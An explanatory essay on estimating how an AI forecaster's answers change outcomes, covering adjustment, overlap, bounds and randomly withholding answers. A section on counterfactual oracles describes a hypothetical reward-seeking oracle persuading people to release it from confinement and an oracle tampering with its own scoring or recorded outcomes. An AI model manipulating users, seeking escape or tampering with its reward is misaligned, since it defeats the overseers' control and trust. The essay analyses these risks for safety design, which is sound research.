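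The opposite error is just as easy to make. If the official had sent the warnings by coin toss but Version 4 treated them as requested by residents, it would predict a rate of 0.42 without warnings. The logged rate would be 0.50, so the warnings would seem to add only 0.08.

Version 4 can avoid both errors if the log records questions and answers separately. When Ortega and colleagues apply their rule to conversations, they similarly treat the model's own words as interventions and the user's words as ordinary evidence. For the warnings that residents asked for, Version 4 would condition on the question, which puts the probability of trouble at 0.8 and the expected shortage rate without warnings at 0.42. It would not treat the warning itself as further evidence about the tanker. The difference between 0.62 and 0.42 is the correct 0.20.

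In the same paper's derivation, an intervention is equivalent to conditioning on an action whose probability doesn't depend on the hidden cause. Version 4 therefore wouldn't need a special rule for old answers if it had the right equation for how each one came about. For example, a warning would carry some information about the tanker if it followed a question, but none if a coin toss decided whether to send it.

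The same approach covers deleted data. Suppose Version 3 forecast 60% after a low reading at the depot, and the developers later deleted the reading. The forecast is then the only trace of it, so Version 4 should use the forecast as evidence about the fuel supply.

Bengio and colleagues specify part of what this requires. Version 3's warning and Version 4's warning are separate variables because they have different dataset labels. A system's answers can't cause the records in its own training data, but they can cause records that developers collect later. By definition, Version 3's answers are past variables for Version 4, so Version 4 must not revise its estimates of them because of its own answers. The consequences of Version 3's answers may enter Version 4's dataset as ordinary observations.

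That last provision covers the old answer's consequences, but the paper doesn't specify how to record the answer itself, the question that prompted it or the rule the scaffold was following when it released the answer. Requirement 3.28 covers queries that set the current system's answers, and leaves open whether a predecessor's answers should count as set or observed. A log with separate fields for the question, the answer and the probability of release would supply much of the missing information, but developers would have to decide how to turn those fields into statements and equations.

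Even with a complete log, Version 4 would have to estimate how residents react to its warnings from how they reacted to Version 3's. The assumption that future variables share equations with past ones allows this estimate. But if Version 3 raised several false alarms, residents may pay less attention to Version 4. A causal model could include a variable for residents' trust in the system, although the predictor would have to infer its value from what they do.

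## When logged answers are enough to isolate their effect

If the town's log lists only tags and outcomes, warnings seem to add 0.44 to the chance of a shortage (0.62 in consulted weeks compared with 0.18 in the others), but the true effect is 0.20. Whether an analyst can recover the true effect depends on what else the log contains and how the system chose its answers.

Collecting more weeks of data wouldn't help. On a hypothetical island, warnings have no effect but supply trouble matters more, so the chance of a shortage is 0.767 in trouble weeks and 0.033 in others. Islanders have trouble, and consult their system, as often as the townspeople do. Their shortage rate is 0.8 × 0.767 + 0.2 × 0.033 = 0.62 in consulted weeks and 0.2 × 0.767 + 0.8 × 0.033 = 0.18 in other weeks. The island's log therefore looks the same as the town's, although warnings add 0.20 to the chance of a shortage in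 the town and nothing on the island.

Statisticians call an effect identifiable if unlimited data, combined with the analyst's assumptions, would leave only one possible value for it. The effect of a warning is not identifiable from tags and outcomes alone.

### Adjusting for supply trouble

Now suppose the log covers 1,000 weeks and the clerk also noted which of them had supply trouble.

| | Warned weeks | Shortages | Rate | Unwarned weeks | Shortages | Rate |
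|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supply trouble | 400 | 280 | 0.70 | 100 | 50 | 0.50 |
| No trouble | 100 | 30 | 0.30 | 400 | 40 | 0.10 |
| All weeks | 500 | 310 | 0.62 | 500 | 90 | 0.18 |

The analyst first compares warned and unwarned weeks of the same kind. The shortage rate is 0.20 higher in warned weeks, both when there is trouble (0.70 against 0.50) and when there isn't (0.30 against 0.10).

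To get the figures for an average week, she weights each rate by how common that kind of week is overall. Half of all weeks have trouble, so the rate with a warning is 0.5 × 0.70 + 0.5 × 0.30 = 0.50, and the rate without one is 0.5 × 0.50 + 0.5 × 0.10 = 0.30.

This procedure is called adjustment. If Y is the outcome and X stands for the recorded circumstances, the effect is the average, over all cases, of

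E[Y | warned, X] − E[Y | not warned, X].

*Non-overlap Average Treatment Effect Bounds* (Susmann, McClean and Díaz, 2025) lists three conditions that make the formula valid. First, the logged outcome must be the one that the case's own warning status produces, which can fail if warnings also influence other towns. Second, X must include every common cause of consultation and outcome. Third, there must be overlap, meaning that the chance of a warning is strictly between zero and one in every kind of case.

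The town has overlap because its residents didn't ask in 100 of the 500 trouble weeks. If they had asked every time, the log would contain no trouble week without a warning, and the analyst would have no figure to use in place of the 0.50. She could see that gap in her table, but the table wouldn't show that a common cause was missing.

### When the inputs determine the answer

So far the system has had only one answer to give. Most prediction systems compute a number for every case, and they compute it from the same inputs that the analyst needs to adjust for. Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang analysed this situation in their 2022 paper. They want to know

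E[Y | X = x, do(Ŷ = ŷ)],

the average outcome for a case with inputs x if somebody sets the announced prediction to ŷ. A developer who knew this for every x and ŷ could work out the effects of a new predictor before deploying it.

A developer who hasn't recorded the old predictions faces the extra error described earlier. For a broad class of error measures, Mendler-Dünner and colleagues prove that this error lies between two fixed multiples of α² times the average squared gap between the old and new predictions, where α is the strength of people's reaction to predictions. The error is zero only if people don't react or the two predictors always agree.

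Recording the predictions removes this obstacle but exposes another. Suppose a school predicts each student's chance of graduating, and its prediction ŷ is a copy of the student's attendance rate x. Teachers expect more of students with high predictions, which helps those students do better. The true chance of graduating is 0.6x + 0.2ŷ. Since ŷ equals x in every row of the log, at least three models fit the log perfectly. The table compares them for a student with 50% attendance after the school switches to a new predictor, which gives this student a 0.2 chance of graduating.

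| Model fitted to the log | Formula | Estimate under the new predictor |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores the prediction | 0.8x | 0.40 |
| Uses only the prediction | 0.8ŷ | 0.16 |
| Correct | 0.6x + 0.2ŷ | 0.34 |

The correct model fits the log no better than an incorrect one. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues prove that this happens with any deterministic predictor, meaning one that always gives the same answer for the same inputs. Their proof takes the true relationship and replaces the announced prediction with the old predictor's output for x. The altered relationship no longer depends on the announced prediction, but it still fits every row because the two are identical throughout the log. It goes wrong only when a new predictor gives a different answer. The effect of the predictions is therefore not identifiable without further assumptions.

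This failure can happen without a hidden cause, as it does here, where the school's log is complete. *Causal Estimation with Functional Confounders* (Puli, Perotte and Ranganath, 2021) studies the same kind of problem, in which the confounder is observed but is a function of other observed data, and concludes that causal inference is then impossible in general.

For the fuel service, then, some effects may be identifiable while others aren't. Suppose Version 3 always announces 60% when a tanker is late and 20% when it isn't. Because residents don't always ask, we can use the log to compare the effects of a 60% forecast and no forecast in late-tanker weeks. But the log contains no late-tanker week with a 20% forecast, so if Version 4 would announce 20% in such a week, we have no direct evidence from the log of how residents would react.

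### Three ways around the problem

Mendler-Dünner and colleagues describe three situations in which the effect of a prediction is identifiable after all.

In the first, the predictions contain some randomness. The log then shows different answers to similar cases, so an analyst can evaluate any new predictor whose answers all had some chance of being released in the same kind of case. Noise that a developer adds to protect privacy can be enough. If the noise is small, the log supports conclusions only about new predictors close to the old one. Lenders can't easily randomize their predictions, because a random prediction of default would mean a random interest rate. Developers of a forecasting service could also withhold some answers at random, though this has drawbacks too.

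The second way out relies on the predictor being more complicated than the world it predicts. Suppose the school's predictor computes ŷ = 0.5x + 0.5x², and attendance itself affects graduation only in a straight line. With the same coefficients as before, the log will show

0.6x + 0.2(0.5x + 0.5x²) = 0.7x + 0.1x².

The x² term can come only from the predictions, so dividing its coefficient by the predictor's x² coefficient gives the correct effect, 0.1 / 0.5 = 0.2. But the analyst must know from another source that attendance has a linear effect. If she allows a curved effect, 0.7x + 0.1x² explains the same log with no reaction to predictions.

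The third applies when the answers are discrete, such as "warning" and "no warning". Suppose the scaffold sends a warning whenever the depot holds less than 5,000 litres. Weeks with 4,990 and 5,010 litres are almost the same except for the warning, so a jump in the shortage rate at 5,000 litres measures the warning's effect. Economists call this a regression discontinuity design. The input must vary continuously, and everything else that affects the outcome must change smoothly around the threshold.

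The second and third results also assume separable effects, meaning that an answer adds the same amount in every case. The town satisfies this because its equations add 0.2 for a warning, with or without trouble, but real residents might hoard much more when the news is already bad. Separability also can't hold everywhere for a probability, since a warning can't add 0.2 to a risk of 0.95. Without separability, the third method gives the effect of a warning near 5,000 litres but not at 500.

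*What Makes Treatment Effects Identifiable?* (Cai, Kalavasis and colleagues, 2025) gives a more general condition that covers all of these cases and is both necessary and sufficient for identifying an average effect. Roughly, any two scenarios the analyst considers possible that imply different average outcomes must also differ somewhere in the data she can observe. The town and the island violate this condition as long as the log leaves out supply trouble. An analyst can satisfy it by collecting more informative data or by ruling out scenarios in advance, for example by assuming a straight line.

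### The census experiments

Mendler-Dünner and colleagues tested their results on partly simulated data. They took the characteristics of 195,665 people in California, such as age, occupation and education, from 2018 US Census Bureau data. They fitted one predictor of income to the real data and another to randomly shuffled incomes, so that the two would disagree. Nobody in the data had seen a prediction, so the researchers simulated how people would react to one. Each person's simulated outcome was a weighted sum of their characteristics, plus α times the prediction, plus random noise.

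They trained models on outcomes generated under the first predictor and tested them on outcomes generated under the second, repeating each experiment ten times. In each setting, they compared models that received the prediction as an input with models that didn't.

| First predictor | Effect identifiable? | Result of adding its prediction as an input |
|---|---|---|
| Linear formula without noise | No | Larger error than leaving it out |
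| Linear formula plus random noise | Yes | Error as low as training under the second predictor |
| Formula with squared terms | Yes | Same |
| Linear formula rounded to four values | Yes | Same |

In the first row, the model learned to multiply the prediction by 1 + α and ignore everything else, like the second model in the school example. This fitted the training data well because the prediction summarised the person's characteristics almost perfectly. But when the second predictor supplied very different numbers, the model made large errors, even when people reacted weakly. The model without the prediction made smaller errors, which grew with α. Adding logged answers to the training data and changing nothing else may therefore make a model worse.

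In further experiments with α fixed at 0.5, even a little noise in the first predictor made the logged predictions useful. The researchers also fitted models of the wrong form to data on income, commuting time and credit. Adding the prediction still helped in most cases, but slightly reduced accuracy when people hardly reacted. Errors also grew as the second predictor moved further from the first. The paper recommends updating a deployed predictor in small steps, so that each version stays close to what the log covers.

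These experiments confirm that ordinary training can find the right relationship when the conditions hold. They don't show that the conditions hold in practice, because the researchers wrote the reaction rule themselves and made it separable in the main tests. The model also assumes that predictions don't change the inputs. That seems doubtful for the town, where hoarding after one week's warning can leave the depot emptier at the start of the next.

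### Predictors that read a large context

A predictor built on a large language model may take depot reports, local news and a resident's question as input. An analyst who adjusts for all this text is less likely to miss a common cause of the answer and the outcome. But the text may also predict the answer almost exactly, leaving too little overlap to compare different answers in similar cases.

*Overlap in observational studies with high-dimensional covariates* (D'Amour, Ding and colleagues, 2017) makes this trade-off precise. Suppose that in every context, the probability that a warning goes out is at least η and the probability that it doesn't is also at least η. Then no classifier can use the context to guess whether the warning went out and be right more than 1 − η of the time. If a classifier guesses correctly 99% of the time, η can't be more than 0.01.

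A related theorem in *The Confounder Trap* (Neubrander, Tierney and Volfovsky, 2026) limits how many cases remain usable. The share of cases with a propensity between a and 1 − a is at most the lowest achievable error rate divided by a. If a program can guess with 1% error whether a warning went out, at most 10% of cases have a propensity between 0.1 and 0.9. With 0.1% error, the limit is 1%, or ten weeks in a log of 1,000 weeks.

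The analyst can avoid some of this loss by leaving out lines of context such as "bulletin sent at 09:00", which reveals that a warning went out but has no separate effect on the fuel supply. If the real common causes do not fully determine whether a warning goes out, the effect remains identifiable and the extra text only makes it harder to estimate, as *Text Rationalization for Robust Causal Effect Estimation* (2025) points out.

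Neubrander and colleagues do something similar when studying how wording affects readers. To measure the effect of a positive review, for example, they hide words such as "loved" and "hated" while a model learns to represent the rest of the text. In their simulations, this improved overlap and reduced bias. They warn against removing everything that predicts the treatment, because confounders predict it by definition. In the town example, this would remove the late tanker, which is a confounder.

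The method's guarantee assumes that either treatment is possible whatever the values of the true confounders. Hiding words can't create this variation if it is missing. For example, if the scaffold uses a fixed rule to turn the depot's stock level into a warning, the analyst has to keep the stock level, which reveals whether there was a warning.

The second way to isolate the effect, which relies on an over-complicated predictor, probably fails for language models too. It works only if the model fitted to the log is too simple to reproduce the old predictor's answers from the inputs. Version 4 will usually be at least as flexible as Version 3, so it could attribute the effect of Version 3's answers to the context.

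Scientist AI's preference for short causal models might help, because "Warnings add 0.2" is a shorter description than one that puts a copy of Version 3's decision rule inside the equation for fuel supply. But if two causal models fit every possible row of the log equally well, the data never change their relative weights. The predictor that split its weight equally between an effect of 0.2 and no effect would still estimate 0.1 after a million weeks.

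Because of the guardrail, the log also has no record of what happens after the release of an answer classified as dangerous. Estimates for those answers have to come from answers classified as harmless.

What people do after an answer may be a better source of variation than the answer itself. Suppose the scaffold sends a warning in every trouble week, and residents hoard in 50 out of 100 such weeks. Shortages occur in 45 of the weeks with hoarding and 25 of the weeks without it. If warnings cause shortages only through hoarding, and nobody hoards without a warning, the shortage rate without warnings would be 25 / 50 = 0.50. The rate with warnings is 70 / 100 = 0.70, so the analyst can recover the effect of 0.20 without data from trouble weeks that had no warning.

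*Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) states the principle that if a forecast affects the outcome only through some action, the chance of the outcome given that action doesn't depend on the forecast. But the log must record hoarding reliably, and the calculation fails if residents hoard mainly when they see a queue at the pumps, because a queue is itself a sign of low stocks.

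### Bounds instead of a single figure

An analyst who can't identify an effect can often still rule out some values, which is known as partial identification. In the log with only tags and outcomes, the analyst can't tell what would have happened in the 500 warned weeks without a warning, or in the 500 unwarned weeks with one. The effect of warnings could be as high as 0.72 shortages per week, if warning every week would have produced 310 + 500 = 810 shortages and never warning only 90. It could be as low as −0.28, if warning every week would have produced 310 shortages and never warning 90 + 500 = 590.

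Charles Manski and James Robins independently derived bounds of this kind around 1990. Susmann and colleagues note that these bounds always include zero, so they can never establish that warnings have any effect. Extra assumptions narrow the bounds.

| What the analyst assumes or records | Possible effect of a warning |
|---|---|
| Only that each week either has a shortage or doesn't | −0.28 to 0.72 |
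| Also that warnings never prevent a shortage | 0 to 0.72 |
| Also that consulted weeks were at least as prone to shortages, with or without a warning | 0 to 0.44 |
| Supply trouble is in the log and is the only confounder | 0.20 |

The assumption in the second row would be wrong if the depot's manager ordered an extra tanker after each warning. The assumption in the third row seems reasonable here, because people ask more when supplies look bad. Under that assumption, the misleading 0.44 is an upper limit.

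When the only problem is missing overlap, the bounds can be much tighter. Susmann and colleagues use the ordinary estimate where there is overlap and worst-case bounds elsewhere. Suppose the depot is empty in 10% of weeks and the scaffold always sends a warning in those weeks. Suppose also that 90% of those weeks have a shortage, and that the effect in the remaining weeks is 0.20. Without a warning, the shortage rate in the empty-depot weeks could have been anything from 0 to 1, so the effect there lies between −0.10 and 0.90. The average effect is therefore between 0.9 × 0.20 + 0.1 × (−0.10) = 0.17 and 0.9 × 0.20 + 0.1 × 0.90 = 0.27.

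The width of this interval, 0.10, equals the share of weeks without overlap. If a fixed rule determined the answer in every week, the width would be 1 and the interval would again include zero. The method also needs outcomes with known limits. The money that residents lose in a shortage, for example, may have no upper limit. When outcomes have no known limits, *Robust Sensitivity Analysis via Augmented Percentile Bootstrap* (2025) suggests estimating the effect only for cases with overlap.

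Analysts can narrow the gap further by assuming that similar cases have similar outcomes. In *Off-policy evaluation beyond overlap* (2023), Khan, Saveski and Ugander assume a limit on how quickly the average outcome can change as circumstances change. Suppose the scaffold always sends a warning below 2,000 litres, and the shortage rate without a warning is 0.50 at that level. If that rate changes by at most 0.10 per 1,000 litres, the rate without a warning at 1,000 litres must be between 0.40 and 0.60. If warned weeks at 1,000 litres have a shortage rate of 0.75, the warning raises the rate by between 0.15 and 0.35.

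The data can't confirm the figure of 0.10 in the region where the scaffold always sends a warning, but an analyst can try several values and see how much the answer changes. Distance is also much easier to define between two stock levels than between two pages of news. Khan and colleagues leave the choice of distance to subject experts, and it isn't clear what those experts should choose for a predictor that reads free text.

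Developers who often replace their models would like to reuse an experiment on an older version. In *Bounding the Causal Impact of ML-assisted Decision-Making via Counterfactual Correctness*, Zhang, Skalnes and colleagues (2026) derive bounds on a new model's effect from a randomised trial of earlier ones. They assume, among other things, that a correct prediction never leads to a worse outcome than an incorrect one. Their example is software that helps radiologists diagnose chest X-rays, and the outcome is the patient's survival.

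The method doesn't carry over directly to the fuel service, because it requires that predictions don't change the true label. That holds for diagnosing pneumonia, but forecasting a fuel shortage can cause one, so whether the forecast is correct depends partly on whether anyone released it. One part of the method may still be useful. Zhang and colleagues assume that when a model defers to the radiologist, its general performance doesn't affect the outcome, and they show how trial data could refute this. Developers could similarly check whether a refusal from Version 3 had the same effect as one from Version 4 in similar weeks. A difference would suggest that residents infer something from the refusals.

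Deriving bounds separately for each question would be impractical for a system that answers thousands of them. *Foundation Models for Partial Causal Identification* (2026) proposes training one network on many artificial causal models so that it can output bounds for new datasets directly. A scaffold with these bounds would still need a rule for using them. In the empty-depot weeks, the effect of a warning could be anywhere from −0.10 to 0.90. A guardrail that acted on the upper end would withhold the warning, and the clerk would then record for the first time what happens in those weeks without one.

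## Withholding answers at random and logging the probabilities

If a fixed rule sends a warning every time the depot is empty, nobody can observe what happens in those weeks without one. Developers can find out by having the scaffold withhold some answers at random, which is called erasure. Because the random draw doesn't depend on late tankers or on what residents have heard, weeks with and without an answer differ, on average, only in whether an answer was sent.

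### The counterfactual oracle

AI safety researchers came to this idea while trying to stop a system from manipulating its users. In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) consider an oracle, an AI system that can only answer questions. As a deliberate worst case, they assume that the oracle is extremely intelligent, that it seeks reward, and that at least one of its possible answers would persuade people to release it from confinement. If its reward can depend on what happens after people read its answer, it will choose such an answer.

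Their counterfactual oracle earns nothing when people read its answer. After it answers a question, a random draw decides whether to erase the answer. Usually there is no erasure, so the operators shut the oracle down with a reward of zero and only then read what it wrote. Occasionally the draw erases the answer. Nobody ever sees it, and an automated system waits for the outcome and scores the answer against it. The reward is

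R = I(E) × S(F, o),

where F is the outcome, o is the answer, and I(E) is 1 if the answer was erased and 0 otherwise. S is a proper scoring rule, which means that the oracle gets the best expected score by reporting its true expectation. One example is −(F − o)², the squared error with a minus sign.

An erased answer can't affect the outcome, because nobody has read it. The oracle's best answer is therefore E(F | E), the expected outcome given that nobody reads the answer. For the fuel service, that is the probability of a shortage if no warning goes out, given what the system knows about the week.

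Armstrong and O'Rourke tried this with a small neural network that predicted the profits of 26 invented companies. If nobody saw the prediction, the companies earned 25, 24, 23 and so on down to 0. If the prediction was public, a company earned 70% of that amount plus 60% of the predicted profit. For example, if the network publicly predicted 6 for a company that would otherwise have earned 6, the company earned 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 6 = 7.8.

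The network learned only from erased predictions. Its error on those fell to zero, but its error on public predictions did not, because it kept predicting 6 for a company that then earned 7.8. This is how the design should behave, but the experiment shows little about manipulation because a network this small could not have attempted it.

The result bears on whether a system can learn how events unfold without its answers, but not how its answers change them. A predictor trained only on weeks when the warning was erased doesn't need an estimate of how warnings change outcomes, because the clerk has recorded what happened without them. The guardrail still needs an estimate of what releasing a warning would do, so somebody must compare the erased weeks with the rest. Developers could make that comparison in a separate program, although the predictor might still learn from other data how people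 react to warnings.

*Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) represents the design as two linked copies of the world, one where people read the answer and one where nobody does. The reward depends only on the second copy, so the system gains nothing by influencing the first. In *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021), erasures happen only in the system's planning model, so real users always get their answers. The accuracy of the no-answer forecast then depends on that model, and an ordinary log can lack the evidence a model needs to distinguish an effect of 0.2 from no effect, which real erasures provide.

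Counterfactual oracles work only for questions whose correct answers will become known even when nobody sees the oracle's answer. Armstrong and O'Rourke give the example of asking whether a medical treatment will work. The oracle learns to answer this only if doctors still test the treatment after an erasure.

They also warn against putting the same question to a second oracle after an erasure. The first oracle might expect this, and would then predict a world in which people read the second oracle's answer. The fuel service has a simpler version of the problem. If it withholds Monday's answer and a resident asks again on Tuesday and gets a warning, the week's outcome is no longer evidence of what happens without a warning. The scaffold should therefore make one draw per week and apply it to every question about that week's fuel.

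### Erasure as a random choice of training cases

In *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes*, Wei Dai (2019) restates the design in terms of ordinary machine learning. The system learns by comparing its answers with outcomes it did not influence. It keeps learning after deployment, so it can adapt when the world changes, and it learns from randomly selected cases. On this reading, erasing an answer means selecting that case for training.

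The choice of which answers to withhold has to be unpredictable to the system. Paul Christiano, in *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data*, argues that the draw should come after the system has committed to an answer. If the system can't tell which cases will be used for training, it can't notice a difference between those cases and the ones it serves, so good behaviour on the first carries over to the second. He thinks most applications don't need this much precaution, and would be surprised if anyone ever had to use a cryptographic random number generator.

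A regular schedule would be a poor substitute for random withholding. If the scaffold withheld its answer on the first Monday of each month, residents would soon notice and ask on the Sunday before. Tankers might also tend to run late at the start of the month, which would reintroduce the confounding.

Making the random draw after the AI system answers also lets the scaffold log the numbers it withholds. The analyst can then compare weeks when residents received "60%" with weeks when the scaffold withheld "60%".

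Random selection also simplifies the predictor's task. Christiano's *Human in the counterfactual loop* describes a machine that flips a heavily biased coin before each decision and consults a human only if it comes up heads, perhaps 0.001% of the time. Otherwise, it acts on its prediction of what the human would have said. As long as the machine can't predict the flip, it can answer this counterfactual question with an ordinary conditional prediction of what the human will say given heads. Similarly, estimating the probability of a shortage under do(answer = no prediction) normally requires a causal model, but if a coin flip determines which answers are withheld, that probability equals the shortage rate in withheld weeks of the same kind.

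In a comment on Wei Dai's post, Alex Turner objected that the physical system that computes the score isn't causally independent of the oracle's output, so an oracle optimizing for a good score could look for ways to tamper with the scoring. Wei Dai first replied that the risk seems much smaller if the answer stays in protected memory until a simple program compares it with an independently recorded outcome. He then conceded that training might still produce a system that tries to change the recorded outcome. *Underspecification of Oracle AI* concludes that counterfactual oracles can be much safer than ordinary ones, but that how much safer depends on which counterfactual the developers choose and how the model represents it internally.

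### Rare erasures and early mistakes

A system that learns only from erased cases learns slowly if erasures are rare. In *Handling adversarial errors*, Christiano calculates that a system that gets feedback on a random 1% of its decisions will on average make 99 bad decisions of some new kind before one is corrected. If it has ten such lessons to learn, it will make about 1,000 bad decisions. He considers this the biggest reason to choose a substantial feedback rate. At a rate of 10%, each lesson would take about ten bad decisions.

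Random checks work worst when few cases matter. In one of Christiano's examples, a system must determine whether the number of primes between 1 and 8,000 is odd or even. The checking procedure repeatedly halves the range and picks one half at random, until it reaches a single number that a person can check. If the system is wrong only about whether 1 is prime, its final answer is always wrong, but each run of the procedure has a 1 in 8,000 chance of finding the mistake.

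If 99% of training rows in Armstrong and O'Rourke's design show a reward of zero whatever the system answered, a learner may also have trouble picking out the few informative ones. Developers can solve this by leaving unerased cases out of training, as Wei Dai's version effectively does.

It is harder to make the system safe while it is still learning. Wei Dai notes that an oracle built with current techniques might perform very badly, possibly harmfully, while it adjusts to new conditions. Developers could train it on historical data first and use erased cases only to keep it up to date. This shortens the dangerous period but doesn't remove it, because the system has the most to learn in conditions that the historical data don't cover.

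Christiano suggests directing feedback to the cases most likely to surprise the system. For the fuel service, the scaffold might withhold more answers in the kinds of week for which the predictor is least reliable. The chance of an erasure would then vary from week to week, and the analyst would have to allow for that.

### Estimating the effect of a warning

The arithmetic is easy when every answer has the same chance of being withheld. Suppose residents asked about fuel in 1,000 weeks. At the town's usual rates, 800 of these weeks had supply trouble and 200 didn't. The scaffold withholds 10% of its answers at random and sends a warning in all the other weeks.

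| | Weeks withheld | Shortages | Weeks warned | Shortages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supply trouble | 80 | 40 | 720 | 504 |
| No trouble | 20 | 2 | 180 | 54 |
| All weeks with a question | 100 | 42 | 900 | 558 |
| Shortage rate | | 0.42 | | 0.62 |

The difference of 0.20 is the effect of a warning. The analyst can calculate it from the bottom row alone, even if the clerk didn't record which weeks had trouble.

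The shortage rate of 0.42 is higher than the 0.30 expected if the town closes the service, because the experiment covers only weeks in which somebody asked. Trouble occurs in 80% of those weeks but in only half of all weeks. An official can calculate the yearly rate by combining the experiment with the ordinary log. Residents ask in half of all weeks, and the shortage rate in the other half is 0.18, so the rate without any answers would be 0.5 × 0.42 + 0.5 × 0.18 = 0.30. This assumes that a warning one week does not affect later weeks in which nobody asks.

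Suppose the developers are reluctant to withhold answers in weeks when a tanker is late, so the scaffold withholds 10% of answers in those weeks and 50% in the others.

| | Weeks with a question | Weeks withheld | Shortages in those weeks | Weight per week | Weighted shortages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supply trouble | 800 | 80 | 40 | 1 / 0.1 = 10 | 400 |
| No trouble | 200 | 100 | 10 | 1 / 0.5 = 2 | 20 |
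| All | 1,000 | 180 | 50 | | 420 |

The raw shortage rate in withheld weeks is 50 / 180 = 0.28, which is too low because more than half of the withheld weeks are quiet. Weighting each withheld week by one divided by its propensity (here, the probability of withholding) corrects this. Each withheld trouble week then counts as ten trouble weeks, and each withheld quiet week counts as two quiet weeks. The weighted total is 420 shortages in 1,000 weeks, which gives the correct rate of 0.42.

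The same correction works for the warned weeks, where the probabilities of release were 0.9 and 0.5. Their raw rate is 534 / 820 = 0.65, and the weighted rate is (504 / 0.9 + 30 / 0.5) / 1,000 = 0.62. Without weights, a warning would seem to raise the rate by 0.37 instead of 0.20.

In symbols, the estimated rate without an answer is

(1/n) × Σ Wᵢ Yᵢ / eᵢ,

where n is the number of weeks with a question. For week i, Wᵢ is 1 if the scaffold withheld the answer and 0 if not, Yᵢ is 1 if there was a shortage, and eᵢ is the logged probability of withholding. Supply trouble doesn't appear in the formula. The analyst can therefore estimate the effect even if the predictor read twenty pages of news that nobody kept, provided that the scaffold logged the probability it actually used. If the log wrongly gave 10% for every week, she would count each quiet week ten times instead of twice and arrive at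 0.50.

### How many answers the scaffold must withhold

Random withholding gives the right figure on average, but any one estimate can be off because the weeks with withheld answers happen to be unusually good or bad. The standard error measures the typical size of this error. For the shortage rate without an answer, p, it is √(p(1 − p)/m), where m is the number of withheld answers. The warned weeks add a little more error to the estimated effect of a warning. With 10,000 questions in total, the figures for that effect are as follows.

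| Share withheld | Answers withheld | Standard error of the effect | Approximate 95% interval around 0.20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 | 0.050 | 0.10 to 0.30 |
| 10% | 1,000 | 0.016 | 0.17 to 0.23 |
| 50% | 5,000 | 0.010 | 0.18 to 0.22 |

Going from 1% to 10% cuts the error by two thirds, while going from 10% to 50% cuts it by much less. Christiano's 0.001% would withhold one answer in 100,000, so probably none of these 10,000. He could choose such a low rate because a capable system can predict what a supervisor would say from many other things it knows about people. The system would have much less evidence for predicting how a town behaves without the service.

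Collecting ten thousand questions from one town would also take almost four centuries if residents ask in 26 weeks a year. Developers would have to pool several hundred towns and assume that residents of different towns react alike. Pooling helps less than the formula suggests if one strike delays tankers everywhere, because many of the weeks then repeat the same information.

Estimating a separate effect for each range of forecasts (0–10%, 10–20% and so on) requires more data. If 1,000 withheld answers are spread evenly over ten ranges, each range has only 100, and the standard error for each is again about 0.05.

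Uneven weights also make estimates noisier. The scheme that withholds 10% of answers in trouble weeks and 50% in others would withhold 1,800 of the 10,000. The weighted estimate of the no-answer rate would have a standard error of about 0.020, larger than the 0.016 from withholding 1,000 answers evenly. Most of the error comes from trouble weeks, where each withheld answer counts ten times.

Doubly robust estimation recovers some of this precision by adding a model of the outcome. The analyst predicts the no-answer shortage rate for every week with a question, then uses the withheld weeks to correct those predictions. Suppose her model is poor and predicts rates of 0.30 in trouble weeks and 0.10 in quiet weeks, for an average of 0.26. In the 1,000-week example, the model predicts 24 shortages in the 80 withheld trouble weeks, but there were 40. Weighting those 16 extra shortages by ten adds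 160 per 1,000 weeks, or 0.16. The predictions for quiet weeks need no correction, so the estimate is 0.26 + 0.16 = 0.42.

The method is called doubly robust because it gives the right answer on average if either the model or the probabilities are right. If the model is right, its errors average out to zero and the weights don't matter. Since the scaffold sets and logs the probabilities, the model can reduce noise if it is good but can't bias the result if it is bad. With the correct rates of 0.50 and 0.10, the standard error in the uneven scheme falls from 0.020 to about 0.014.

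### What to randomise

Withholding an answer is not the only thing that a scaffold can do at random.

| What varies at random | Example | What an analyst can estimate | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release | Send the forecast or send nothing | Effect of an answer compared with none | Some people go without an answer |
| Value | Round 63% to 60% or 70% | Effect of a slightly higher or lower forecast | Covers only small changes |
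| Wording | "60% chance of a shortage" or "40% chance that fuel will last" | Effect of the phrasing | Doesn't show the effect of the information |
| Encouragement | Text a reminder that residents can ask | Effect on people who ask because of the reminder | Needs many more cases |

Developers can vary the announced value without misleading residents on average. If the predictor computes 63%, the scaffold can announce 60% with probability 0.7 and 70% with probability 0.3, which still averages 63%. Residents get a less precise answer, and the log then contains different answers to similar cases. But the analyst learns only how residents' responses differ between 60% and 70%. Announcing 20% instead of 63% would provide more informative data, but it would deceive people.

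Of the four, only release directly shows what happens when the answer isn't consulted. Weeks when the answer is withheld still need a message that doesn't itself alarm residents, such as "The service withholds one answer in ten at random". The log should distinguish these random withholdings from the guardrail's refusals, which aren't random.

### When people ignore an answer or get it elsewhere

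A scaffold controls what it sends, but some residents won't read a warning, and others will hear about one that the scaffold withheld. Suppose that warnings reach people in 90% of the weeks in which the scaffold sends one, and in 30% of the weeks in which it doesn't, perhaps because residents put the same question to another service. If a warning that reaches people adds 0.20, the shortage rates are

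- with the answer sent: 0.42 + 0.9 × 0.20 = 0.60
- with the answer withheld: 0.42 + 0.3 × 0.20 = 0.48

Dropping the weeks that didn't go to plan would undo the randomisation. The comparison would then be only between weeks in which people heard a sent warning and weeks in which they heard nothing. People pay more attention when there is already a queue at the pumps, so the remaining warned weeks would be worse than average for reasons unrelated to the warning.

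The safe comparison keeps every week in the group the draw assigned it to. Statisticians call the difference, here 0.60 − 0.48 = 0.12, the intention-to-treat effect. Developers need this figure to decide whether to send warnings.

To estimate the effect of hearing a warning, the analyst divides the draw's effect on shortages by its effect on the share of weeks in which people heard a warning, which gives 0.12 / (0.9 − 0.3) = 0.20. This is an instrumental-variable estimate, with the random draw as the instrument. It requires that the draw affect shortages only through people hearing the warning, and that withholding an answer never cause people to hear a warning they otherwise wouldn't have heard. If the effect varies, 0.20 applies only to weeks in which the draw changed whether people heard the warning.

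The leak also affects the counterfactual oracle. A predictor trained on these erased weeks would learn a rate of 0.48, and its developers might mistake that for the rate without any warning, which is 0.42. Two developers who each run such an oracle can create this problem for each other, as a comment under Wei Dai's post points out.

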